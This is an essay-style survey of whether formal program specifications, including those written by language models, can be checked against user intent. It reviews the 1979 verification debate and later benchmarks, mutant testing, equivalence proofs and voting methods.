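The letters in Communications of the ACM were replies to the best-known attack on program verification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians do not believe a theorem just because someone has written down a proof. They read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result, and they find errors along the way. Even this can be slow. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. A formal proof about a program may run to thousands of tedious lines that nobody will read. De Millo and colleagues concluded that no community of readers could form around these proofs, and that verification was "bound to fail".

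The paper remains famous and disputed. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when the computer scientist Harry Lewis chose it for a collection of 46 classic papers, one of Lewis's colleagues complained of the overreach in the title.

Maurer answered in 1979 that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. People trust the compiler, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could point to verified compilers, hardware components and parts of operating systems. They agreed that proof is a social activity but saw no conflict with formal verification. Events since then have supported their view, and machine-written proofs have further weakened the 1979 case against verification. But this dispute was about whether people can trust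 a proof that a program meets its specification, and the two-intents argument grants that they can.

In one paragraph of their 1979 paper, De Millo and colleagues argued that programmers start from an informal requirement and end with a formal text, so at some point they have to cross from one to the other, and the crossing cannot itself be formal. They thought this self-evident. They said that, as antiformalists, they would not object to verification on these grounds, and they described the point as more "hair-splitting" than the difficulty they raised next. Maurer accepted the point. He distinguished the correctness of the program from the correctness of the specification, and wrote that "we have no way of proving what users want". Asperti and colleagues adopted his answer that a full argument for correctness needs both a formal step and an informal one.

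The two-intents argument leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Evidence, formal or not, is useful to the extent that it reveals the intent. An informal remark such as "no, get rid of both 2s" can show which intent is meant, even though an entirely formal test suite may still fit many.

De Millo and colleagues also wrote that proving a program agrees with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, developers revise each in light of the other. Maurer thought this argument undervalued the proof, which is still necessary once the specification is right. The concern about independence is stronger when a single model writes both the program and the specification.

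Two other letters raised objections that differ from each other. Harvey Abramson, of the University of British Columbia, asked who would verify the verifier, and then who would verify the program that did so. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, argued that even a working verifier could show only that two encodings of a specification agree, not that either matched what the people who asked for the system intended. De Millo and colleagues treated both letters as variations on the question of who verifies the verifier, but only Abramson's regress is about whether the checking program works. A proof checker small enough for people to inspect would largely stop that regress, while Turner's objection would hold even if the verifier were perfect.

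Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof that an American early-warning system was correct would have prevented it from mistaking the rising moon for a missile attack in 1960. Designers first form a model of the problem and then write a program in terms of that model. A proof can relate the program to the model, but it doesn't show whether the model fits the world. Smith therefore doubted that proofs of correctness for automatic nuclear launch systems should reassure anyone.

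Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, calls this conclusion about verification "drastic" and disputes that reliance on a model rules out rigorous proof. Jackson's account of requirements supports a moderate version of that reply, since engineers can test assumptions about the environment separately once the designers have stated them. Smith's warning still applies to any assumption nobody thought to write down. In a blog post by egdaylight, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson sides with Smith, saying that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements and that formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models".

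Smith's problem can arise even when the intent is clear. Everyone wanted the warning system to report missiles and ignore the moon, so the fault lay in the designers' assumptions about what the radar would detect. In the "remove duplicates" example, by contrast, nobody has a false belief about the physical world, but the two readings still differ.

The philosopher James Fetzer placed the gap between the program and the machine that runs it. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that algorithms are logical structures, which people can prove things about, whereas programs are causal models of those structures. A running program's behavior depends on a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee that a machine will behave as expected. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

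The article provoked an angry response. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to Communications of the ACM, objected that Fetzer had misrepresented the goals of the field, which had never included an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied to one critic that he had consistently allowed for verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On that view, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests, because a proof about a program can be valid as mathematics and still depend on assumptions about hardware.

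Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify any real program against any specification. One step of logic proves that any program running on real hardware meets a specification logically equivalent to "true". The refutation succeeds only because that specification requires nothing, so it also illustrates how little a proof may be worth without a check on the specification. If machines never failed, Fetzer's concern would disappear, but the user who wanted [1, 3, 4] would still get [1, 2, 3, 4].

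### Objections to the argument

Context often settles what a request means. For example, a request to sort a list of exam marks for a table headed "best results first" leaves little doubt about the order. When context excludes every other intent, the argument does not rule out automatic certification.

The strength of the argument depends heavily on how strictly we take the word "fit". If an intent fits the evidence whenever it is logically possible, almost no evidence will ever settle what a user means, because the user might always have some bizarre exception in mind. This makes the argument nearly impossible to refute but less interesting, since the same doubt applies to most human knowledge. If we count only intents that a reasonable person might have, many requests are settled, but someone has to decide which intents are reasonable. A checker can make that decision explicit by issuing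 a conditional certificate, such as "if the user means one of these two readings, this specification is faithful". An approved test that distinguishes the two readings can make such a certificate valid, though the condition itself remains uncertified.

The more serious cases are those in which context favours the wrong reading. In the Ansible example, context made sending the file from the controller the likelier reading, and all six models chose that reading. Models can also detect that a request is ambiguous. Dai and colleagues note that the task about rotated words, whose description does not mention an empty second word, is one of 20 that every model in an earlier experiment identified as ambiguous. A checker could decline such requests and ask the user. But to avoid all errors it would have to detect every ambiguity, and when all the models favour the same reading, there may be no disagreement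 to reveal one. Dai and colleagues write that disagreement can reveal plausible alternatives but cannot determine which one the user intended.

Even a very good model can't get around this by predicting what each user wants. Suppose that nine out of ten people who type "remove duplicates" want to keep one copy of each number. Even with an accurate estimate of that proportion, a model that accepts the corresponding specification will be wrong for one user in ten. More generally, if *p* is the probability of the most likely intent given *E*, accepting a specification faithful to that intent will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and no checker that accepts on the same evidence can do better. A better model may estimate *p* more accurately or extract more information from the evidence, but it can't distinguish between two users who have supplied identical evidence.

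More information can raise *p*, such as a record that this user is cleaning survey data and last week dropped every respondent who had answered twice. If the model had enough information to predict every answer the user would give on reflection, its evidence would determine the user's intent and the argument would no longer apply. But the user's answer about a case they have never considered may depend on how someone phrases the question, so there may be no single answer to predict. Before relying on the model as infallible, people would also need a way to establish that it was, which brings back the regress.

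The obvious way to judge a checker is to measure its error rate. Suppose it accepts 300 specifications, chosen at random from those it will face, and the people who made the requests find every one faithful. Standard statistics then gives 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted specifications is below about 1%. With 3,000 specifications and no errors, the bound falls to about 0.1%. Such results are good evidence that automatic checks are useful, and engineers justify relying on many other imperfect instruments in the same way.

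A bound on the error rate, estimated from a sample of specifications that people have examined, is still not certification. The bound never reaches zero, and it describes a population of specifications rather than the particular one a user has. It also assumes that the people who examined the sample made no mistakes and that future specifications will resemble past ones. If a new model starts writing the specifications, the old error rate may no longer apply. Sampling the behaviour of a single specification has the same limit. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of machine-written specifications for Verus, tests whether each one accepts observed correct input-output pairs and rejects sampled incorrect ones. It describes the results as "finite-sample evidence".

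The last objection is that the argument seems to show that nobody can certify a specification, not just that software can't. A human reviewer also works from a specification and some evidence, and people make mistakes.

This is true of most reviewers. A Dafny expert who knows only that someone typed "remove duplicates" has no more information than a checker does, and whichever reading they approve will be wrong for one of the two users. The user, however, knows which result they want, or can decide when someone shows them the choice. If they had left the case open, their decision settles what they intend, and a checker cannot make that decision for them unless they have delegated it.

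But users can also approve the wrong specification, so the argument gives no reason to think that human review certifies specifications. It shows only that the missing information must come from someone who has it or has the authority to supply it.

Even after the objections, the argument still shows that no automatic check can certify a specification when the evidence leaves the intent open. It does not rule out a check that provides strong evidence that a specification captures the intent. A checker that was wrong about one in ten thousand of the specifications it accepted would not certify any of them, but it could be more reliable than the people it assisted. Experiments are needed to determine whether any existing check comes close to that.

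## Checking a specification against tests and faulty programs

The most common automatic check uses tests as a proxy for intent. Each test is an input, or an input paired with an output, that someone has labeled right or wrong. A faithful specification agrees with every correctly labeled test, so any disagreement means that either the specification or the label is wrong.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these tests into four kinds. Its example is a program that returns the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

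| Test | Right verdict | Fault if the specification gives the other verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Find 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | precondition accepts the input | weak |
| Find 2 in [3, 2, 3] | precondition rejects the unsorted input | over-strict |
| Find 24 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], output −1 | postcondition accepts the output | over-strict |
| Find 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], output 3 | postcondition rejects the output, since the leftmost 20 is at position 1 | weak |

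A postcondition that accepts too much makes a specification weak, but a precondition that accepts too much makes it over-strict, because the program must then give right answers on inputs it was never meant to handle. For example, a binary search would fail verification if the precondition did not require a sorted list.

Ordinary test suites mostly contain correct outputs, and the specification `ensures true` accepts all of them. To detect weak specifications, a checker also needs incorrect outputs, which it can get by altering correct ones or by running faulty programs.

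### Testing a specification that cannot be run

Running a program on a test is easy, but many specifications cannot be run. The "if and only if" postcondition for shared elements makes a claim about every whole number, and a computer cannot try them all. In 2024 Lahiri proposed turning each test into a small theorem instead, a method called symbolic testing. It keeps the specification and replaces the program with one that fixes the inputs and returns the output under test. In simplified form:

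```
method Shared(xs: seq<int>, ys: seq<int>) returns (out: seq<int>)
  ensures forall e :: e in out ==> e in xs && e in ys
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |out| ==> out[i] != out[j]
{
  assume xs == [3, 4, 5, 6] && ys == [5, 7, 4, 10];
  out := [4, 5];
}
```

If Dafny proves that this program meets the postcondition, the specification accepts [4, 5] for these inputs. To test a wrong output, we change the last line. With `out := [6]` the proof fails, as it should, because 6 is not in the second list. With `out := [4]` the proof succeeds, which shows that the specification is too weak to reject this wrong output. The method doesn't need a real program for the task.

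A failed proof is harder to interpret, because a verifier can fail to prove something true. Lahiri counts failure as rejection, but tries wrong outputs only after Dafny has proved that the specification accepts the right ones. The two proofs differ in a single value, so Lahiri conjectures that they need nearly the same reasoning and that a failure usually means rejection. Some proofs about particular values are still difficult, such as showing that 97 is prime, where the verifier may have to check every smaller number separately.

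Agarwal and colleagues ask Verus to prove that the specification accepts the test, and separately to prove that it rejects the test, so they don't have to treat a failed proof as a verdict. If neither proof succeeds, they compile the specification into an ordinary Rust function and run it. This works when phrases such as "for every position" range over a fixed, finite set. The Verus feature they extended normally also generates a proof that the compiled function matches the specification. They left that proof out because it could fail even when the function was good enough for testing, so verdicts from running the function depend on an unproved translation.

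*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each Lean postcondition with a runnable version and proves that the two agree on all valid inputs and outputs. Any number of tests can then run without further proofs. Lean could derive the runnable version automatically for 35.5% of the 3,037 programming problems, and a language model wrote it for the rest.

Their attempts to prove agreement exposed errors in 31 problems that had already passed the tests and a review by language models. In 19 of them, the error was in the original postcondition, which the tests never run. Without the proof, a specification could pass every test even though the formula used in the final verification was wrong.

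### Specifications that experts had labelled strong

Lahiri tried symbolic testing on the Dafny specifications that Misu and colleagues had reviewed by hand. The tests, which Misu and colleagues had copied into Dafny, came from MBPP, a crowd-sourced collection of short Python problems with three tests each. A script altered each correct output in up to five ways, for example by dropping a list element or adding a random number to an integer. A specification's score was the share of altered outputs it rejected.

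The tool could process 64 of the 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those that reviewers had labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 and those they had labelled "weak" scored below it. One exception was the shared-elements specification, which was labelled strong but scored 0.6.

Lahiri found two more weak specifications with the same label. One was for a program that should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it allowed a million for the list [1, 2]. The other was for removing one list's elements from another, and it allowed the empty list as a result.

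Other specifications labelled strong failed on supposedly correct outputs because the tests contained errors. Someone copying the tests from Python had entered the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. The 2024 paper lists three tasks with copying errors of this kind, while Lahiri's 2026 article gives two and describes them as inconsistent specifications. The checker reports the same disagreement whether the specification or the test is wrong, so a person has to find out which one to correct.

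### Contracts that reject every faulty program

A mutant is a program altered on purpose, usually by a small change such as replacing `<` with `<=`. If its output differs from the reference program's on some input, that output can serve as an example of a wrong answer. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) used faulty programs this way and found that a correct postcondition from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 could reject, on average, about three quarters of the distinct faulty programs, though the share varied with the prompt.

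Rejecting most mutants is much easier than rejecting all of them. Dai and colleagues cite a result from *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) on GPT-5's contracts, meaning preconditions and postconditions together. Of the contracts that raised no false alarm on the reference program, only 39.5% rejected every mutant.

Richter and Wehrheim had GPT-5 write ten contracts for each of 164 Python problems in HumanEval+, a benchmark with reference programs and reference preconditions. They counted a contract as free of false alarms if CrossHair, an automatic tool, searched for 60 seconds and found no input on which the reference program broke it. This was true of 81.1% of GPT-5's contracts. The mutants, or faulty programs, were incorrect solutions to the same problems by an earlier version of ChatGPT. Each problem had between 4 and 233 mutants, with a median of 55.

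It is unclear what the 39.5% is a share of. According to the table's caption, it is a share of the contracts without false alarms, which is how Dai and colleagues read it, but according to a sentence in the text, it is a share of all GPT-5's contracts. If the text is right, about 49% of the contracts without false alarms rejected every mutant.

The 39.5% also depends on supplying inputs already known to expose each mutant. When CrossHair had to find those inputs itself, the figure fell to 29.9%. That drop partly reflects the limits of CrossHair's search, since a contract may forbid a wrong output that the tool never finds.

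On 83 of the 164 problems, at least one of GPT-5's ten contracts rejected every mutant, so the model could often produce a contract that passed, but not reliably on one attempt. Richter and Wehrheim's prompt achieved 39.5%, while an older prompt that asked only for postconditions achieved 7.3%, mostly because its contracts allowed invalid inputs and so raised false alarms.

In this experiment, HumanEval+ defined correct behavior through its reference programs and preconditions. The contracts had to reject wrong programs written by an old language model, so a contract could pass and still allow mistakes that this model never made.

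### Results from newer benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues take their tests from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Its official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", in which a contestant submits an input meant to break another contestant's program that has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, it becomes a test that the precondition should reject. If the input is valid, the site judges the program's output, and the postcondition should accept or reject that output accordingly.

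Contest organisers set the standard of correctness, and contestants looking for real mistakes choose many of the hard inputs. In a 2026 article, Lahiri calls for wrong outputs that reflect the errors people and AI systems naturally make. This approach comes closer to that than random changes do.

The benchmark has 581 problems, with an average of 55 wrong outputs per problem. Agents see three sample tests, none of which shows an input or output that the specification should reject. The remaining tests stay hidden until the agent submits its specification.

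| Model | Passes the tests it should accept | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

The gap is largest for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should have but also accepted something wrong. Three open-weight models passed only 21.5% to 25.5% of problems, partly because many of their specifications did not compile, so those scores also measure familiarity with Verus.

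A model that writes a wrong specification for a problem may still be able to write a correct program for it. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, all with exactly one correct output per input. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. Describing every acceptable output in logic is a different task from computing one of them, and models have been trained on it far less.

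Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead compare a model's specification with a reference specification in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks adapted from earlier Dafny collections and from student work in a verification course. At least two authors reviewed each task. The researchers made wrong outputs by altering correct ones, and checked that the reference specification rejected all of them.

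For a task that removes the item at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong outputs are [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4], and each breaks a different clause of the reference postcondition. If that postcondition had lacked a clause, no wrong output could have tested for it, because the reference would have accepted any output that broke only the missing clause.

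In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification that passed on 52.3% of the tasks at the first attempt. Wang and colleagues report much higher scores for newer models, including one they trained using test results as part of the reward:

| Model | First attempt, description only | First attempt, description and tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 86.2% |
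| AuXSpec-27B | 84.5% | 91.9% |

Including tests in the prompt doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The tests may have clarified what the tasks required, or they may only have shown the expected format.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often specifications that pass their automatic checks are wrong. The checks include tests, which use correct outputs from LeetCode reference solutions, and a review of each specification by language models. Two of the researchers read 100 accepted specifications that their trained models had written. Ten were wrong, all in the precondition. If the sample was representative, the true error rate is probably between about 5% and 18%.

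An author also reviewed 300 of the benchmark's own problems, which had passed the same kind of checks, and found errors in 21. In nine of these, the postcondition and its runnable version were based on the same misunderstanding of the problem. A proof that the two agree cannot detect such an error, and the tests had not exposed it either.

### How a wrong specification passes every test

For almost any finite set of tests, we can construct a wrong specification that passes all of them. The three MBPP tests for shared elements use six lists, each with four elements. Suppose we make the repaired "if and only if" specification apply only when the first list has four elements. The new specification is identical to the repaired one on the tested inputs, so it accepts the same right outputs and rejects the same wrong ones. But when the first list has five elements, it allows any output.

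The same construction works whenever some output would be unacceptable on an untested input. Hiding the tests makes it harder to tailor a specification to them, but a specification can still be wrong by accident on an input the tests omit.

A model is unlikely to write such an odd condition by accident, but the same three tests also fit ordinary misreadings. None of the lists contains a repeat, so a specification that keeps repeated shared numbers passes. The expected outputs, [4, 5], [3, 4] and [13, 14], are all in ascending order, so a specification that requires ascending order also passes. Both specifications are wrong for a user who wants each shared number once, in any order.

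More wrong outputs help only if the method of producing them can reveal the fault. Suppose a specification accepts a fraction *q* of the wrong outputs that a generator produces. If the generator draws *n* of them independently, the specification rejects them all, and so passes, with probability:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Lahiri's tool made at most 15 draws for any one specification. A specification that accepts a fifth of the wrong outputs would pass all 15 about 3.5% of the time, and one that accepts a twentieth would pass 55 draws about 6% of the time. But if the generator never produces the kind of output that the specification wrongly accepts, the specification will pass no matter how many draws are made.

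Agarwal and colleagues found that extra tests exposed fewer and fewer new failures, and they suggest that their test set exposes most of the failures that tests of this kind can. This result does not show how many failures a different kind of test would expose.

*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) compares mutants made using fixed rules with mutants made using a language model. A noticeable fraction of the postconditions that rejected every mutant of one type accepted at least one of the other. In one example, a set of postconditions for a distance function checked the type of the result and special cases such as the distance between two equal points, but accepted a mutant that started its running total at one instead of zero when the points differed.

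Combining sources of mistakes therefore helps. For one of their benchmarks, Dai and colleagues used 1,618 real wrong submissions and 969 faulty programs written by GPT-5.5. But they caution that rejecting a faulty program shows only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output observed from that program.

*Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026) shows that a faulty program can pass verification when the tests miss the fault. Its method proves programs correct using contracts for the libraries they call, and it tests those contracts instead of proving them. The researchers planted 30 faults on execution paths so rare that testing would miss them. When a language model wrote contracts tailored to the calling program, the method verified 11 of the 30 faulty programs, relying on false contracts that had passed the tests. With more general contracts, it verified none of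 them. The contracts describe existing library code, not a user's wishes, but gaps in the tests undermine the proofs in the same way.

### When a mutant is acceptable

A specification that accepts a mutant is not always weak, because the altered program may still do what the user wants. Some changes, which produce what are called equivalent mutants, have no effect on behaviour. For example, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one stops at the same point whether its condition is `i < n` or `i != n`, as long as `n` is not negative. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general.

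Other mutants behave differently but acceptably. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one. Each of its target programs can return only one output for a given input, but the user may accept others. The natural program for finding shared elements always returns [4, 5] on Lahiri's inputs, although many users would also accept [5, 4]. If a checker counted [5, 4] as wrong, it would score the faithful specification lower than one that requires ascending order.

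An over-strict specification can therefore score well if the score counts only rejected mutants. Tests with several correct outputs for the same input help to correct this. Contest sites such as Codeforces can supply them because their judging programs accept any valid answer. Even then, the judging program implements one reading of the problem. In Dai and colleagues' task about rotated words, for example, a program that returns False for an empty second word counts as faulty, although the description doesn't specify the result for that case.

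*SWE-Proof* (2026) applies the mutant check to specifications for real issues in software repositories. It uses the developers' fix as the standard of correctness. A specification must accept a reference program that mirrors the fix and reject a version with the original bug. The verifier rejected all 1,709 buggy versions, and about 99% of another 25,457 mutants made by small systematic changes to the reference programs. *SWE-Proof* does not require a specification to reject every one of these mutants, because the verifier's search can miss a fault even when the specification is good, and a strict rule would then discard that specification.

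*MutDafny* (2025), which presents a tool that mutates Dafny programs, does not settle why 19,424 mutants survived. Each could indicate a weak specification, a weakness in code that calls the altered part, or a harmless change. The paper reports five weak specifications in a set of 24 files. One was the specification for removing one list's elements from another, which Lahiri had already found to allow the empty list.

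## Checking a specification against other formalisations and model critics

A test checks a specification at one input. Proving the specification equivalent to another formalisation of the same request covers every input, so it rules out differences that a test suite might miss. The other formalisation may come from an expert or from a second attempt by a model. Other checks can translate the specification back into words or use a model critic to judge it.

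### Proving equivalence with a reference specification

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems in Lean. Each has an English description and a human-written reference specification. A model reads the description, writes its own specification and tries to prove it equivalent to the reference, meaning that every program that meets one also meets the other. Lean checks the proof.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three coding agents this way in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. One of them, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, wrote at least one "arguably valid" specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%) in up to three rounds. It proved equivalence with the reference for only 67 (41.6%).

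In the first round, the agent wrote its specifications from the descriptions alone. Its proof attempts ended as follows:

| Outcome, as Claude diagnosed it | Problems |
|---|---|
| The two specifications are equivalent | 59 |
| The reference is faulty | 66 |
| The two differ, but both are defensible readings | 22 |
| Claude's specification is faulty | 9 |
| Both are faulty | 1 |
| The attempt ran out of time | 4 |

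Over the three rounds, Claude found faults in 80 references, about half the benchmark. Earlier work that tested the references on generated inputs had flagged only 18 problems. Sosso and colleagues sent Claude's findings to CLEVER's authors, who accepted all of them. Their agreement matters because Claude blamed the reference seven times as often as itself, which invites suspicion.

In 48 of the 80, the trouble lay in how the reference used Lean. Twelve of these lacked parentheses they needed. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, a study of ways to grade specifications, describe the effect on CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle with base *a* and height *h*. Here `→` means "implies" and `∧` means "and":

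```
probably meant:  (a = 0 → result = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result / a = h)
as Lean reads it: a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result / a = h))
```

The second version requires nothing unless the base is zero, so it allows an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. The specification that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the same problem requires an area of 3. A checker that used the reference as its standard would reject the better specification.

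Another 15 references used "and" where they needed "if". No program can satisfy "the input is valid and the output is right" when the input is invalid. In 21 references, the author had misread the description, for instance by confusing the median of a list with the midpoint between its smallest and largest values.

Verifying programs against the references exposed only about half of these faults, because a program can easily satisfy a weak reference. Claude still proved a program correct for 34 of the 81 problems whose reference or supporting definition was faulty.

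The 98.8% figure has weaker support than the findings about the references. The Claude agent that attempted each equivalence proof also decided whether the new specification, which Claude had written, was defensible. Sosso and colleagues inspected the results, but the CLEVER team reviewed only the verdicts on its own benchmark. When Claude later wrote programs for its own specifications, it found some defects that the comparison had missed.

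The check works much better when the reference specification is sound. Claude proved equivalence for 65 of the 80 problems whose reference had no fault. For 13 of the other 15, the two specifications were different but defensible readings of the description.

A valid equivalence proof can fail to show that two specifications describe the same task. CLEVER requires a proof that any program meeting either specification on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs. Suppose both specifications require something impossible for the empty list. No program meets either, so they count as equivalent, even if one otherwise describes sorting and the other reversing. Claude produced two proofs of this sort. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

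Equivalence proofs can also be hard to find. Nair and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four configurations on the tasks in CLEVER and VERINA, and searched automatically for proofs that the generated specifications were equivalent to the reference ones. The search succeeded on at most about 2% of the VERINA specifications it tried in any configuration, and on none from CLEVER. One task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort the result. The generated specification required a strictly ascending list with the same members as the input, and the reference required a sorted rearrangement of the input with its duplicates removed. These mean the same thing, but the search found no proof, and the paper rightly records such cases as inconclusive. Claude, which could work on a proof for up to an hour, did far better, so agents may remove much of this difficulty.

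Scores that measure how closely a specification resembles the reference take less computation but don't measure meaning. Nair and colleagues found a specification that was provably equivalent to its reference but scored only 0.435 out of 1 for structural similarity. Other specifications scored 1 because the software had compared only fragments.

A comparison also has to include the precondition. To demonstrate this, Nair and colleagues wrote specifications for a program that must return any number larger than its input. One had the right postcondition but the precondition `False`. It scored perfectly on the postcondition tests, accepting every right output and rejecting every wrong one. But no input satisfies `False`, so the specification covered none of the inputs the program was for, and every program meets it. The experiment shows that a check confined to postconditions would miss this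 mistake, but not how often models make it.

### Voting among drafts

Most requests come without a reference specification. A checker can instead have a model write many drafts and accept the most common one. A solver groups equivalent drafts, so formulas that look different but mean the same thing count together. The method assumes that the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

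Dai and colleagues show this assumption failing on a task that asks for the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. They asked the model Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 drafts. Eight were equivalent to the weak specification that allows −1 for any list, and five were correct, so voting selects the weak one. More drafts would make this outcome more likely. At the same rates, the weak specification would beat the correct one more than 99% of the time with 300 drafts.

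The same problem affects any author and checker that tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misreads one request in ten, there is only one way to misread a request, and the checker accepts the author's specification when their readings match. The error rate among accepted specifications then depends on how often they misread the same requests:

| Misreadings | Both right | Both wrong | Checker accepts | Wrong among accepted |
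|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half of them shared | 85% | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| All shared | 90% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The check cuts the error rate from 10% to about 1% if the errors are independent, but if they are fully shared, it accepts everything and the error rate stays at 10%. Shared errors make the check less effective while raising the rate of agreement, so a high rate of agreement is not reassuring by itself.

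Adding drafts to a majority vote helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If 11 drafts each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about three times in 10,000. If they shared every misreading, the majority would be wrong one time in ten, however many drafts there were.

Models can also make the same mistakes as people. In the CLEVER experiments, three of the specifications that agents proved equivalent to a faulty reference repeated the reference's mistake. GPT-5.4 wrote two of them, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, wrote the third. Example tests supplied in a later round exposed the error in one of GPT-5.4's specifications.

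### Two languages for one request

Dai and colleagues try to make a model's errors less alike by having it formalise each request in two languages built for the purpose. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts the drafts' formulas into pieces and builds two small languages from the pieces. Both languages can express every draft, but each draft has a different structure in each.
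3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver compares the specifications across the two languages, and the method accepts those that have an equivalent in the other language.

A draft of the form "if *p* then *q*" might have two parts in one language, the construct "if *p* then …" and the *q* that fills its gap, and three in the other, with separate constructs for "if … then …", *p* and *q*. The model then cannot write the formula in one language and swap the symbols to get the other. If the languages differed only in vocabulary, it could, and it would probably carry its mistakes across.

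On the task about the last drop in a list, the correct drafts in both languages included pieces that allow −1 only when the list has no drop. The model used these pieces in both languages, and the method accepted correct specifications where voting had picked a weak one.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval+ and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of competition problems. They used GPT-5.4 mini, and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without extended reasoning, and limited every method to 30 responses per task. The accepted specifications rejected 98.6% of buggy program variants on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench. The strongest alternative for each model averaged 92.8% and 78.3%.

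Those percentages leave out any accepted specification that failed the tests on correct outputs. The picture is less flattering when we count all accepted specifications and ask how many both allowed the correct outputs and rejected every buggy variant. These are averages over the three model settings, and they tolerate some tests on correct outputs that the solver could not settle:

| Method | Tasks with an accepted specification (HumanEval+ / LiveCodeBench) | Accepted specifications that passed (HumanEval+ / LiveCodeBench) |
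|---|---|---|
| Keep every valid draft | – | 36% / 21% |
| Voting | 73% / 49% | 58% / 44% |
| Two languages | 30% / 9% | 67% / 58% |

The two-language method is the most reliable of the three, but at least a third of the specifications it accepts still fail. Most of these failures involve correct outputs. On LiveCodeBench, every accepted specification from Qwen3.6-Flash that allowed the correct outputs also rejected every buggy variant. The other accepted specifications forbade a correct output, excluded a valid input through the precondition, or too often left the solver without an answer. Excluding a valid input is more dangerous than forbidding a correct output because it weakens the specification.

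The method accepts no specification for most tasks, but the models' initial drafts included a correct one for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a specification for far more tasks than that, so it must often have been wrong. For someone about to rely on a proof, leaving a task unresolved is better than accepting a wrong specification.

Using two languages reduces shared errors modestly. Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+ the rate fell from 25.2% for pairs in ordinary logic to 21.9% for pairs across the two languages, and on LiveCodeBench it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The same model still interprets the same sentence, and the specifications in both languages come from the same drafts. Wrong acceptances made up 39% of the method's 216 failures, mostly on tasks where none of the drafts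 was correct.

The structural difference between the languages seems to matter. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a random half of the drafts and dropped the structural requirement, the share of accepted specifications that passed fell by about 15% in relative terms. The full method used 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

### Translating the specification back into words

In back-translation, a model given only the finished formal specification describes it in words, and the checker then compares that description with what the user asked for.

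One version automates the comparison by having a model turn the description into a second formula and a solver test whether the two formulas are equivalent. This comparison doesn't use the original request, so if the translations are perfect, every specification passes, even a wrong one. For example, the weak specification for the last drop in a list would be described as something like "the output is −1 or the position of the last drop". Translating that sentence correctly into a formula gives the same weak specification, so it passes.

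This check detects whether a specification changes when it is translated into English and back. It helps if wrong specifications tend to be more convoluted than right ones and so more likely to change. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly true. Among the specifications that survived the round trip, 55% passed on HumanEval+ and 29% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 36% and 21% of all valid drafts. Voting did better on average. The round trip also accepted at least one draft for 65% of HumanEval+ tasks and 52% of LiveCodeBench tasks, again far more than the share of tasks for which a correct draft existed.

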